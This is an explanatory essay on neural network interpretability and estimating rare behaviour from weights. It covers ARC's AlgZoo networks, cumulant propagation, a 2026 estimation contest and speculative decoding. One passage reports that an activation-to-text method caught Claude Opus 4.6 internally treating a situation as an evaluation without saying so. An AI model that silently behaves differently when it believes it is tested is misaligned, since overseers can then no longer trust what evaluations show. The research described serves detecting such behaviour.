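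Even if the hypothesis is correct, trained networks need not be simple. A network made of ten million narrow rules, each with only a few inputs, would fit Furman's definition of a program and still have a very long description.

### Arithmetic by rules of thumb

Language models seem to do arithmetic with a collection of narrow rules. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues located the parts of several models that are mainly responsible for their answers to simple sums. They found a small set of important neurons that each respond to a numerical pattern, such as one of the numbers falling within a certain range. Each neuron then promotes answers that fit its pattern. For 47 + 36, for example, one rule might favor answers in the eighties and another might favor answers that end in 3. Neither rule computes the sum, but 83 is the only answer both favor. Nikankin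 and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics" and found that it was already the main source of the models' accuracy early in training.

Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark reached a different conclusion in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025). They found that three mid-sized language models represent numbers on a helix, which combines circles like those above with a straight line for the number's size. They propose that the models add by combining the helices of the two numbers, much as the small network combines angles.

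Both accounts could be partly right. On a circle that repeats every ten numbers, all numbers ending in 3 share a position, so a neuron that responds to that position looks like a rule for numbers ending in 3. The same network may therefore look like a bag of rules when researchers study individual neurons and like an algorithm when they study the whole layer. These two descriptions differ greatly in length, so how complex a network appears depends partly on which one researchers use.

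Kumar and colleagues trained networks to draw pictures and found disconnected pieces inside them that interfere with each other, which they call a "fractured entangled representation". These networks are harder to interpret than a bag of rules. Kumar and colleagues tested for this kind of representation by varying one weight at a time. Changing a single weight in the evolved network that draws a skull can open and close the mouth, while changing a weight in the SGD-trained network tends to distort the picture in ways that don't correspond to any part of a skull.

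### How readable are neurons in large models?

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that large networks are much tidier than most researchers think. He helped with the original study of InceptionV1, which found neurons that each responded to apparently unrelated things, including one that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons for all its concepts uses the same neurons to represent unrelated ones. If that is right, single neurons mean little, and researchers have to train a second network to separate the concepts before they can study them.

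Cammarata now thinks that he and his colleagues misread the evidence. In the original InceptionV1, almost none of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. He retrained it with later improvements in network design, keeping the size and training data the same, and could easily interpret 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller ones used coarser concepts, such as a single neuron for many kinds of car, rather than mixing unrelated concepts.

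Cammarata reports a similar change for language models. A 2023 OpenAI project that he started could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons by its most generous measure. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a newer model, he estimates that roughly 90% have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. He counts the two directions of a neuron's activity separately. Some odd combinations make sense once researchers follow a neuron through training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

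Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as one job and whether weak responses are included. Ignoring weak responses may be reasonable on average. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) cites related work at Goodfire in which removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations raised a model's loss by only 2.9%. As with rounded weights, though, the weak activations could still matter in rare cases.

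A network with readable neurons can also still be complex. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons in the layers that Cammarata studied, and one of his examples is a neuron for the *Titanic*. If his estimates hold, the model looks more like an enormous encyclopedia than like spaghetti code. We could look up any entry, but a complete description would still be very long. A label also doesn't specify how strongly a neuron responds or how its output combines with thousands of others, and predicting the model's answers requires both.

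### AlgZoo

In January 2026 ARC released *AlgZoo*, a set of small networks with 8 to 1,408 weights, trained on four kinds of algorithmic task. ARC has spent the most time on the networks that take a list of numbers and output the position of the second-largest. The largest of these networks that ARC more or less fully understands has 32 weights. ARC also put substantial effort into understanding one with 432 weights, but did not succeed.

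ARC requires an explanation of a network to yield a mechanistic estimate of its accuracy, deduced from the weights instead of from test results. A description of what the neurons do isn't enough if it doesn't account for how often the network is right.

These networks are recurrent, meaning they read one number at a time and update a small set of hidden neurons after each. A neuron's new value is a weighted sum of the latest number and the previous values of all the hidden neurons, or zero if that sum is negative. After the last number, the network uses the hidden neurons to score each position and picks the position with the highest score. With $d$ hidden neurons and $n$ numbers, the network has $d + d^2 + nd$ weights.

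The smallest network that ARC describes in detail has two hidden neurons, reads two numbers and has ten weights. The second-largest of two numbers is just the smaller one. ARC's analysis led to a hand-built version that is always right, which works as follows:

1. The first neuron adds the latest number, subtracts its own previous value and adds the other neuron's. The second neuron does the opposite.
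2. Suppose the numbers are 3 and 5. After the 3, the neurons hold 3 and 0.
3. After the 5, the first neuron holds 5 − 3 + 0 = 2. The second would hold −2, so it becomes 0.
4. The score for the first position is the first neuron minus the second, or 2. The score for the second position is −2. The network picks the first position, which has the smaller number.

In general, the score for the first position is the second number minus the first, before any rescaling.

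The trained network has the same pattern of positive and negative weights, but they don't cancel perfectly. For some inputs, it effectively multiplies the two numbers by factors that differ by about one part in 2,048 before comparing them, so it can go wrong when the numbers are almost equal. If we plot all pairs of numbers on a plane, the mistakes fill two thin wedges that together cover about one part in $2\pi \times 2048$, or 1 in 13,000. This estimate closely matches the measured error rate and took only a handful of operations to calculate. Estimating such a rare error by testing would take tens of thousands of runs.

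ARC got this result by checking each region of the plane in which the network acts as a linear formula. The number of regions grows exponentially with the number of steps, so the method soon becomes impractical. For the network with 32 weights, which reads three numbers and is 98.5% accurate, ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the work. The resulting estimate took about as much computation as an equally accurate estimate from testing the network. ARC also built a version by hand that is 99.99% accurate.

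The network with 432 weights has 16 hidden neurons, reads ten numbers and is 95.3% accurate. ARC found recognizable parts in it. Two neurons, numbered 2 and 4, together keep track of the largest number so far. At each step, neuron 2 takes on the sum of their previous values, and neuron 4 records how far the latest number exceeds that sum:

| Latest number | Neuron 2 | Neuron 4 | Sum (largest so far) |
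|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 7 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| 5 | 7 | 0 | 7 |

Three other neurons use this pair. One computes the gap between the largest number so far and the latest one. The other two do the same, but one leaves out the second-to-last number and the other leaves out the third-to-last. Leaving a number out is useful because the maximum falls only if that number was the largest, and the new maximum is then the second-largest number.

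This looks like the start of a compact algorithm, and ARC completed it by hand. Its version uses 22 hidden neurons to calculate the maximum with each of the ten numbers left out, and is 99% accurate. But the trained network has only 16 neurons. Most of the 11 that ARC couldn't explain have dense connections to the others, and ARC couldn't match most of them to parts of the hand-built version. Its description of the other five is approximate, with larger errors for the more complicated ones. ARC therefore has no good estimate of the network's accuracy, and says that a method of estimating it as efficiently as random testing does would be a major research breakthrough.

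One reader found in the comments that neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8 closely follow a simple formula based on the two largest numbers so far and how long ago the largest appeared. Another set every input except the two largest to zero, and the network was then right every time, so its mistakes come from interference by the smaller numbers. Removing almost any neuron greatly reduced accuracy. Later analysis in the discussion showed that the hidden neurons trace out a spiral as the network reads the list, and that the position on the spiral encodes where a number appeared. A correction about a quarter as large indicates whether the largest or the second-largest number came first.

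ARC replied that this seemed to be getting close, but asked for an estimate of accuracy that used correlations deduced from the weights. The reader had instead observed the correlations by running the network. The spiral may well describe most of what the network does, but it does not yet explain why the network is right 95.3% of the time rather than 90% or 99%.

A one-line program can solve the task, but the network gets almost 5% of inputs wrong, and those mistakes are part of the function it computes. At 32 bits per weight, the whole network takes up only 13,824 bits, but researchers still can't use this short description to predict how often the network fails.

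### Which networks researchers explain

Some of the largest interpretability teams have stopped aiming for complete explanations. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Smith says Google DeepMind's team moved during 2025 from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems with more direct uses. Anthropic's team announced a similar change in December 2026. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) says the team had aimed to break networks into understandable components and describe how these interact to produce behaviour, but a complete account proved difficult. The team now concentrates on work that can help with safety within about 18 months.

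Many of Lindsey's reasons are about urgency. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading what they write reveals less. Models have also misbehaved in ways the company needs to investigate now. Methods that translate a model's internal activity into text have proved more tractable, but they are not yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one such method. It trains one language model to turn a list of internal activity values into a written description, and another to recover the values from the description alone. The values are harder to recover if the description leaves out important information. In tests of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model's internal activity represented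 the situation as an evaluation but its output didn't mention this. The method can be very useful even though it shows only what information is present at one point in the computation, not how the weights produced it.

The change in priorities is evidence that complete explanations are hard to find with current methods. It is not evidence that trained networks lack structure, because the counting argument shows that even a very short program can look patternless. The weights for modular addition would have looked like any other table of numbers before Nanda and colleagues found the circles in them.

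The successes are also a biased sample, because researchers tend to choose tasks with known exact solutions and to publish the networks they can explain. Earlier attempts to fully understand networks focused on tasks such as modular addition and checking whether brackets balance. Even if only one network in a hundred had a readable algorithm, most of the networks described in the literature could still have one. AlgZoo is more informative in this respect because ARC also published the networks it couldn't explain.

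Some apparent successes may not be real. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out that several popular interpretability methods produce plausible explanations even of networks with random weights. Their title, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. Standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it tested many regions without correcting for chance matches. Méloux and colleagues recommend testing every explanation against a specific alternative.

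A natural way to test whether a structure comes from training is to look for it in an untrained network. The circles for modular addition pass this test because they are absent early in training. For Cammarata's audit, the equivalent would be to label the neurons of an untrained copy of Qwen3-32B in the same way and count how many seem to have one main job. ARC's standard includes a similar check. An untrained version of the 432-weight network would pick the right position about one time in ten, so even a plausible explanation would be wrong if it predicted 95% accuracy for that network.

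## Estimating behaviour from the weights without running the network

A network with random weights contains no learned algorithm to reverse-engineer, but its average behaviour can still be easy to calculate without running it. For example, if a ReLU unit's inputs are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, the weighted sum it receives is also normally distributed, with a variance equal to the sum of the squared weights. If that variance is 1, the unit's average output is exactly $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about 0.40.

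A unit in the next layer adds up many such outputs. If they are nearly independent and no small group of weights dominates, the total again closely follows a bell curve, as the number of heads in many coin flips does, and we can repeat the calculation. Someone could choose weights that break these conditions, but nearly all settings of random weights in a wide network meet them, so a network with typical weights is predictable.

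### The matching sampling principle

ARC wants to estimate how often a model would do something catastrophic, even if this is too rare to show up in samples. Suppose a second program, the catastrophe detector, reads the model's outputs and flags the dangerous ones.

ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives an example of how understanding the programs could help. Suppose the detector raises a flag only when three conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. If we know from the structure of the model and the detector that the conditions are independent, the probability of a flag is

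$$10^{-6} \times 10^{-6} \times 10^{-6} = 10^{-18}.$$

Seeing even one flag would take about $10^{18}$ runs. Estimating the three probabilities separately takes about three million runs, or fewer if we also understand why each condition holds.

The estimate depends entirely on the claim that the three conditions are independent. If they always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times higher. A few million runs would probably reveal such an extreme case, but distinguishing a probability of $10^{-18}$ from one of $10^{-12}$ would require examining the programs themselves.

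ARC's matching sampling principle is a conjecture that understanding a network's structure is always at least as useful as sampling. It says that for every network layout $M$ there is an estimator $G$, and for every weight setting $\theta$ there is an explanation $\pi$, at most a constant factor longer than $\theta$, such that for every tolerance $\varepsilon > 0$:

1. $G$ takes no longer, up to a constant factor, than running the network on $1/\varepsilon^2$ inputs.
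2. Its average squared error is no larger than those runs would give:
$$\mathbb{E}_c\Big[\big(G(\theta,\pi,c,\varepsilon) - \mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big)^2\Big] \le \varepsilon^2\,\mathbb{E}_c\big[\mathrm{Var}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big].$$
3. $G$ is mechanistic.

The network's input has two parts, a context $c$ and the rest, $x$. The estimator has to predict the average output over all $x$ for a randomly chosen $c$. If there were no context, $\pi$ could contain the right answer. Because there are too many contexts to list an answer for each, $\pi$ has to contain something more general.

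ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but gives an example of what the term rules out. Suppose a rough argument from the weights suggests an average output of 0, but the network outputs 1 on all 100 inputs tested, out of $2^n$ possible inputs. Sampling would give an estimate of 1, whereas a mechanistic estimator must return $100/2^n$, because it has no explanation for why the other inputs would behave like those 100. If the network does always output 1, ARC believes there is a short explanation of why, and the estimator may return 1 only if it is given that explanation.

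The explanation covers structure and leaves out random detail, like the structural part of a description in the definition of sophistication. For example, suppose a circuit with 100 input bits ignores all but ten of them, and by chance outputs 1 on 49% of the 1,024 combinations of those ten. The explanation should include the fact that only ten bits matter. The estimator can then find the 49% by trying all 1,024 combinations. No explanation could save it much of that work, which is why ARC aims only to match sampling in the general case.

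Matching the accuracy of sampling is a weak requirement for rare events. Suppose the budget is a million runs and the probability of a catastrophe is $p$. An estimator that always outputs zero has a squared error of $p^2$, while sampling has an expected squared error of about $p/1{,}000{,}000$. Always outputting zero therefore satisfies the second condition whenever $p$ is below about one in a million. The principle would be useful for safety only if estimators that satisfy it are much more accurate than it requires. ARC expects them to be on networks with a lot of structure, including trained ones.

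### Cumulant propagation

ARC started with random networks. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, studied multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), the plainest kind of network, in which every unit in a layer feeds every unit in the next. Their networks have $L$ hidden layers of $n$ units each and compute

$$M(x) = W^{(L+1)}\phi\big(W^{(L)} \cdots \phi(W^{(1)}x)\big),$$

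where each $W$ is an $n \times n$ matrix of weights and $\phi$ is the activation function, usually ReLU. The weights are independent draws from a bell curve with variance $2/n$, and each of the $n$ inputs is a draw from a standard bell curve. The task is to estimate the average of each output over all inputs.

Most theory of random networks describes averages over many networks, but an estimator for this task has to use the weights of one network. Averaged over all networks, the expected output is zero, because each weight is as likely to be negative as positive. In a single network with one hidden layer, however, each expected output is typically about 0.8 above or below zero, depending on the weights.

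Wu and colleagues use cumulants, numbers that summarize a probability distribution. The first-order cumulants are the averages of the units, and the second-order ones are their variances and covariances. Third-order cumulants measure lopsidedness in single units and in how two or three units vary together. Every cumulant above second order is zero for a bell curve, or its version in many dimensions, so these higher cumulants measure how far a layer's activity departs from a bell curve.

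Cumulant propagation carries these numbers through the network one layer at a time. When it tracks only the first two orders, it works as follows:

1. Start with the inputs, which have averages of 0, variances of 1 and covariances of 0.
2. Multiply by the weights. If the averages are $\mu$ and the covariance matrix is $\Sigma$, they become $W\mu$ and $W\Sigma W^\top$. This step is exact.
3. Apply the activation function to each unit. Treat the unit's input as a bell curve with the average and variance from step 2, and calculate the average and variance of the output with a one-dimensional integral.
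4. Update the covariance of each pair of different units by $\Sigma_{ij} \to c_i c_j \Sigma_{ij}$, where $c_i$ is the average slope of the activation function. For ReLU, this is the fraction of inputs on which unit $i$ is active.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for each hidden layer, then multiply by the last matrix and report the averages.

For example, two ReLU units might have inputs with averages of 0, variances of 1 and a covariance of 0.1. Each unit is active half the time, so step 4 gives their outputs a covariance of 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.025. If the two inputs follow a joint bell curve, the exact covariance is 0.0258.

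Step 4 uses only the first term of a series in powers of the covariance. In a wide network, the covariance between two different units is typically of order $1/\sqrt{n}$, so the later terms quickly become negligible. A unit's variance is its covariance with itself, which doesn't shrink with width, so step 3 calculates it exactly. Wu and colleagues found that without this exact calculation and a related adjustment, the error stops falling as networks get wider.

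The full method tracks cumulants up to some order $K$. Multiplying by the weights is still exact apart from rounding, and a longer formula estimates how the activation function mixes cumulants of different orders.

### How much computation it saves

Sampling with a squared error of $\varepsilon^2$ takes about $1/\varepsilon^2$ runs. Each run takes about $n^2$ operations, so the total is of order $n^2/\varepsilon^2$.

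Cumulant propagation up to order $K$ has a squared error of order $1/n^K$. A table of all the $K$th-order cumulants has $n^K$ entries, and the basic method takes about $n^{K+1}$ operations. For $K \ge 3$, Wu and colleagues found a compact way to store the largest table, which reduces the number of operations to about $n^K$. At order 3, for example, the method takes about $n^3$ operations to reach a squared error of about $1/n^3$. Sampling would need $n^3$ runs of $n^2$ operations each, or $n^5$ in total, to reach the same error.

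The saving can be a factor of $n^2$, but only a factor of $n$ is guaranteed in general, because $K$ must be a whole number. If we need an error slightly smaller than order 2 provides, we have to do all the work for order 3, which takes $n^3$ operations, against about $n^4$ for sampling. The guaranteed total is therefore of order $n/\varepsilon^2$, instead of $n^2/\varepsilon^2$ for sampling.

This guarantee has several conditions. The squared error $\varepsilon^2$ must be at most of order $1/n^2$, and as the network gets wider it must stay above some fixed power of $1/n$. For larger errors, the theorem guarantees only that the method matches sampling. The number of layers is fixed, and the proof covers only polynomial activation functions. This excludes ReLU, although Wu and colleagues believe they could extend the proof. The error is also an average over random networks, so the guarantee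 doesn't cover a network with deliberately chosen weights.

The method also works on ReLU networks of realistic width. Wu and colleagues tested it on networks 256 units wide, comparing its estimates with nearly exact answers obtained from about 17 billion samples per network. With four hidden layers, the best versions generally beat sampling by a factor of 10 to 100 for the same number of operations, and they kept an advantage across budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude. With two hidden layers, the factor was around 1,000. Spreading the sampled inputs out evenly improved on ordinary sampling by a factor of at most about ten.

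These comparisons count arithmetic operations. When measured by running time, cumulant propagation often does worse than sampling, because ARC did not seriously try to optimize the code for real hardware.

### Rare events

To test the method on rare events, Wu and colleagues replaced the last activation function with a threshold that outputs 1 if its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise. The average output is then the probability of crossing the threshold, and this probability varied widely between networks. They used the method at order 3 on networks with width 256 and four hidden layers, and compared it with sampling that used about as much computation, enough for 5,695 runs.

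A sample of 5,695 will usually miss an event whose probability is well below one in 5,695. When the event does appear, sampling greatly overestimates its probability, so always guessing zero would be more accurate on average. Cumulant propagation had a relative error of less than 30% for events with a probability of about one in 570,000. It beat every alternative the researchers tried until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times lower than one in 5,695.

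Estimating behaviour from the weights works for a random network because we can infer a lot about its rare behaviour from its common behaviour. For example, if an input follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a variance of 1, we can calculate that it exceeds 5 about once in 3.5 million draws without seeing it happen. The third-order cumulants then correct for lopsidedness. But a trained network might have a dangerous behaviour that depends on one very specific combination of inputs, and the averages, variances and lopsidedness of its units might give no sign of it.

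ARC hopes eventually to train networks on such estimates instead of on samples. A very rare disaster may never come up in ordinary training, in which case training can't teach the network to avoid it. In a small demonstration, Wu and colleagues trained a network 8 units wide to imitate a random one 16 units wide, using only cumulant estimates of the error. This worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary SGD, perhaps because the estimates are reliable only for random weights and training makes the weights less random.

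### Deep networks and the 2026 contest

Each layer's approximations add to the error. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error is at most of order $(L/n)^K$, which roughly matches their measurements. At order 3, going from 4 layers to 32 would multiply the squared error by up to $8^3 = 512$, while the error from sampling doesn't rise with depth. In their tests with eight hidden layers, the method was already worse than sampling at order 4.

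In 2026 ARC and the contest platform AIcrowd invited the public to find better algorithms for these networks. Entrants could use any method, including sampling, but ARC strongly expected that the best methods would not use it. The first prize round used networks 256 units wide and 32 layers deep.

Sampling did better in that round. Henry (2026), in *Stabilizing Cumulant Propagation at Depth 32*, ran ARC's published code at order 2 on 40 of the contest's networks. Its average squared error was about 39 times that of his own sampling entry. Another entrant switched from a method that tracked averages and covariances to a sampling method and scored 23 times better (*Variance reduction beats closure refinement*).

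Higher orders didn't solve the problem. In *A technique census of Phase 1* (2026), a survey of the published entries, Henry reports that the gain from ARC's order-3 code fell from 46-fold at 4 layers to 1.3-fold at 32 layers, where the code was also unstable. At order 4, the computer ran out of memory.

Henry also investigated why the errors build up. When he gave the method the true averages and covariances of the previous layer, a single step at layer 32 had an error of $1.16 \times 10^{-6}$, slightly better than his sampling entry. Running the method through all 32 layers gave an error 52 times larger. Correcting the averages after every layer removed almost all of the extra error, but correcting only the covariances made the result worse. Apparently, errors in the covariances partly cancel errors in the averages, so a correction that improves each layer on its own can make the final estimate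 worse.

Henry then fitted corrections to the errors the method makes when it runs through the whole network. This reduced the final error about eightfold, but his sampling entry was still more accurate.

The published entries are a small part of the contest, and the highest-ranked teams in this round had not published their methods when Henry compiled the survey in August. But the organizers also concluded that the best methods tended to be variations on sampling. They announced in AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* that the next round would use networks 1,024 units wide and 16 layers deep, partly to make cumulant propagation more competitive.

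In the new round, an entry that adapted ARC's method scored about 200 times better than the best sampling methods the entrant had tested on these networks. The score multiplies the squared error by the share of the computing budget used. *Everything we tried* (504aldo, 2026) describes the entry, which tracked cumulants up to order 3 and ranked around tenth in September. ARC's order-3 algorithm would have needed 3.7 times the allowed budget. The entrant reduced the computation mainly by rearranging the calculation and by storing lopsidedness from earlier layers in less detail. Adding a rough estimate of the fourth-order cumulants halved the error with almost no extra computation. That estimate uses a table of 16 numbers fitted to eight example networks, so the method isn't purely deductive.

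The conjectured formula helps to make sense of these results, because it depends on the ratio of depth to width:

| Networks | Layers | Width | Depth ÷ width | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | 2 | 256 | 1/128 | About 1,000 times better than sampling |
| Wu and colleagues | 4 | 256 | 1/64 | 10 to 100 times better |
| Wu and colleagues | 8 | 256 | 1/32 | Worse than sampling at order 4 |
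| Contest, first prize round | 32 | 256 | 1/8 | About 39 times worse at order 2 |
| Contest, second prize round | 16 | 1,024 | 1/64 | About 200 times better, with an adapted method |

The networks in the second prize round have the same ratio of width to depth as the networks where Wu and colleagues found a clear advantage. The rows use different measures and baselines, so the sizes of the advantages aren't directly comparable. Large language models are also usually far wider than they are deep, but they have attention and other components that this method doesn't handle. Nobody yet knows whether any mechanistic method can match sampling on random networks that are very deep or narrow.

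### Why trained networks need advice

Cumulant propagation treats the activity in each layer as nearly a bell curve and tracks the simplest departures from it. ARC's summary of the results, *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, explains that specific departures of much higher order can become important in trained networks.

For example, suppose training has produced 20 units that are each on for half of all inputs, and that any 19 of them behave like independent coin flips, but the number on among all 20 is always even. Only the 20th-order cumulant that involves all of them reveals the connection. A method that stops at order 3 would treat all 20 as independent. If a later part of the network outputs 1 when an odd number of them are on, the method would predict an output of 1 for half of all inputs, although the network never outputs 1 there.

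Tracking every 20th-order cumulant isn't feasible, because a layer of 256 units has about $10^{48}$ of them. But including the one that matters is easy if someone points it out. ARC calls such information advice, and the explanation $\pi$ supplies it in the matching sampling principle. Random networks need no advice because they are very unlikely to contain such a pattern.

ARC hopes to build up the advice during training. Every network starts with random weights, which the current method can handle if the network is wide enough for its depth. If each training step changes the weights only slightly, an algorithm might update the advice to match. ARC compares this to a proof by induction, with random networks as the base case and the update as the inductive step. It expects the inductive step to be much harder.

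The advice might be a new probability distribution over weights that incorporates the network's structure, so that the trained weights look like a random draw from it. The trained network would then be a typical member of a collection, and we could predict its behaviour from what nearly all members have in common. Such a distribution would also compress the weights well.

ARC doesn't think this idea works quite as stated, because a network could begin by applying a one-way function to its own weights and then use only the result. The structure that matters might then be present in the result but very hard to detect in the weights, so compressing the weights would miss it.

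ARC has made partial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer, in which only the output weights are trained. The advice stores the coefficients of a polynomial that approximates the network. If the hidden layer is wide enough, the advice can hold all the coefficients needed, and ARC believes an algorithm could learn them alongside SGD. ARC still needs a fast enough way to turn the coefficients into an estimate. Even for the 432-weight network in AlgZoo, ARC had no mechanistic estimate as efficient as ordinary testing.

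It isn't clear whether trained networks are harder to predict than random ones. Finding a suitable method is harder, because the same few statistics no longer work for every network. But a trained network's structure could make it easier to predict given the right advice, as in the example of the three independent conditions. ARC's plan relies on this possibility.

### The computational no-coincidence conjecture

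The plan also assumes that useful advice exists. ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* bases this assumption on the mathematician Timothy Gowers's proposal that if an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. For example, if 11% of the digits of π were 3s, instead of the expected 10%, we would expect to find some explanation, even if it fell short of a proof. ARC sees the very low loss of a trained network as a similar coincidence, since a random network would almost never achieve it.

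ARC uses reversible circuits to make this idea precise. Their gates never send two different inputs to the same output, so each circuit only rearranges the possible strings of bits. A circuit $C$ that turns $3n$ bits into $3n$ bits has property $P$ if no input ending in $n$ zeros produces an output ending in $n$ zeros.

This would be an extraordinary coincidence in a random circuit. There are $2^{2n}$ inputs that end in $n$ zeros. If the circuit behaves like a random rearrangement, each of their outputs ends in $n$ zeros with probability $2^{-n}$, so we expect $2^n$ such cases. The chance that there are none is about

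$$(1 - 2^{-n})^{2^{2n}} \approx e^{-2^n}.$$

When $n = 10$, the circuit has 30 bits. About a million inputs end in ten zeros, and we expect 1,024 of their outputs to end in ten zeros too. The chance that none do is about $e^{-1024}$, or one in $10^{445}$.

Some circuits do have the property, but for a reason. A circuit that flips every bit has it because the zeros at the end all become ones. The computational no-coincidence conjecture says that there is always a reason of this kind and that it is always short enough to check. Formally, there is an algorithm $V$ that runs in polynomial time, takes a circuit and an advice string $\pi$, and satisfies two conditions:

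1. For every circuit with property $P$, there is a $\pi$ of polynomial length that makes $V$ accept.
2. For 99% of random reversible circuits, no $\pi$ makes $V$ accept.

The first condition prevents $V$ from missing any circuit with the property, and the second prevents it from accepting everything.

The advice doesn't have to be a proof. Suppose a circuit leaves its first $n$ bits unchanged and scrambles the other $2n$ with no visible structure. Only those $2n$ bits affect whether the circuit has property $P$. Of their possible arrangements, $2^n$ end in $n$ zeros, and each of these has a $2^{-n}$ chance of producing an output that also ends in $n$ zeros. The chance that none does is about $1/e$, or 37%. Some of these circuits therefore have the property by luck, and there may be no further explanation. $V$ has to accept every circuit with the property, so it should accept any circuit of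 this kind once the advice points out the unchanged bits, even though the property may well be false for that circuit.

If the 99% were 100%, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most researchers in the field believe is false. NP = coNP would mean, for example, that whenever a logical formula has no solution, there is a short proof that it has none. ARC's version is much weaker because $V$ can make mistakes on unusual circuits and on up to 1% of random ones. ARC thinks that the conjecture, if true, is probably impossible to prove from the standard axioms of mathematics. A proof would have to show that no circuit has property $P$ purely by luck.

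In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) propose random neural networks as a test case for the conjecture. A coincidence is surprising only if the network's outputs on different inputs are nearly independent. Dunbar and Aaronson show that wide random networks have this property when the activation function is nonlinear and its average output is zero for inputs drawn from a bell curve. Tanh qualifies, but ReLU doesn't, because its output is never negative, so all the units have positive averages and different inputs produce similar outputs. Subtracting the right constant from ReLU fixes this.

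The conjecture is about whether explanations exist, so it could be true even if nobody can find them in a reasonable time. Still, ARC says a disproof might lead it to lose faith that neural networks have explanations in its sense, and to change direction.

### Obstacles to using advice

ARC has drawn attention to posts by David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, that examine several obstacles to its plan. ARC's own work also raises some, including the source of the inputs. The calculation can start from the known cumulants of a bell curve, but there is no formula for the text that people type into a chatbot. Wu and colleagues consider handling inputs that are available only as examples a key challenge. An estimator for a language model would need some description of the text as well as the network, and a mistake in that description could hide a rare failure.

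ARC has a second version of the principle that also covers finding the advice. In this version, an algorithm monitors the training run and produces the advice in the same amount of time as training, up to a constant factor. If it took exactly as long as training, it would double the cost of producing a model, which ARC considers worthwhile to avoid a catastrophe. The algorithm also gets information that the finished weights may not reveal. For instance, if the training procedure tried many random networks and kept one with an unusually high output, the weights might look like any other random draw, but the algorithm would have monitored the selection.

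The advice could be as long as the network and just as hard for a person to understand, and the estimator can't necessarily check it either. ARC argues that this is acceptable because a proof of the second version would guarantee accurate estimates on average over the random choices made in training, though errors could still be large in an occasional training run. Requiring the estimator to check the advice would give more protection, but ARC thinks each estimate could then take longer by a factor of up to the length of the weights. For a model with billions of weights, that could mean billions of times longer.

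## Cheaper models that predict larger ones

No mechanistic method can yet estimate what a language model will do, but companies already save time by running smaller networks that predict much of what their models write. In speculative decoding, a small draft model predicts the next few tokens and the large model checks them all at once. *When Does Better Acceptance Pay?* (Zhou, Nie and colleagues, 2026) lists several recent models that support speculative decoding, including Qwen3.8 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The acceptance rate, the share of predicted tokens that pass the check, measures how well a small model can predict a larger one.

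### How speculative decoding works

When a language model serves few users at a time, most of the time it takes to produce a token goes into moving the weights from memory to the processor, so checking five tokens together takes little longer than producing one. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2022), in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding*, use this spare capacity as follows:

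1. The small model writes $\gamma$ tokens, one at a time. Call the probability it gives to each token $q$.
2. The large model runs once on the text and all the guesses, which gives its own probability $p$ for each guess.
3. Starting from the first guess, the algorithm keeps each token with probability $p/q$, or always if $p$ is at least $q$.
4. At the first rejection, it discards the remaining guesses and draws a replacement token, with probabilities proportional to $\max(0, p-q)$.
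5. If every guess passes, the large model's run also supplies one extra token.

This procedure produces text with exactly the large model's probabilities. Suppose there are three possible tokens. The small model gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the large model gives them 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. The algorithm accepts a guess of the first token five times in six, the second two times in three and the third always, so accepted guesses produce the three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The remaining 0.2 is the chance of a rejection, which always produces the third token because it is the only one to which the small model gives a lower probability than the large model does. The totals are therefore 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, the same as the large model's probabilities.

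The acceptance rate in this example is 0.8. In general it is

$$\alpha = \sum_x \min\big(p(x), q(x)\big),$$

averaged over the contexts in which the models run. Each run of the large model produces at least one token. It produces a second if the first guess passes, which has probability $\alpha$, a third if the first two pass, and so on. If $\alpha$ is the same at every position, the expected number of tokens per run is

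$$1 + \alpha + \alpha^2 + \dots + \alpha^\gamma = \frac{1-\alpha^{\gamma+1}}{1-\alpha}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.8$ and $\gamma = 4$, this is about 3.4.

Speculative decoding saves time but not arithmetic. In this example the large model processes five tokens to produce 3.4, so it performs about one and a half times as many operations as usual. The technique as a whole is therefore not a predictive shortcut, though the draft model alone may be one, because it gets most of the tokens right with far less computation.

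### How often the guesses pass

*Speculative Decoding* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that a 70-billion-weight model accepted 75% of a 1-billion-weight model's guesses on grade-school maths problems. Each guess takes roughly a seventieth of the arithmetic the large model uses per token.

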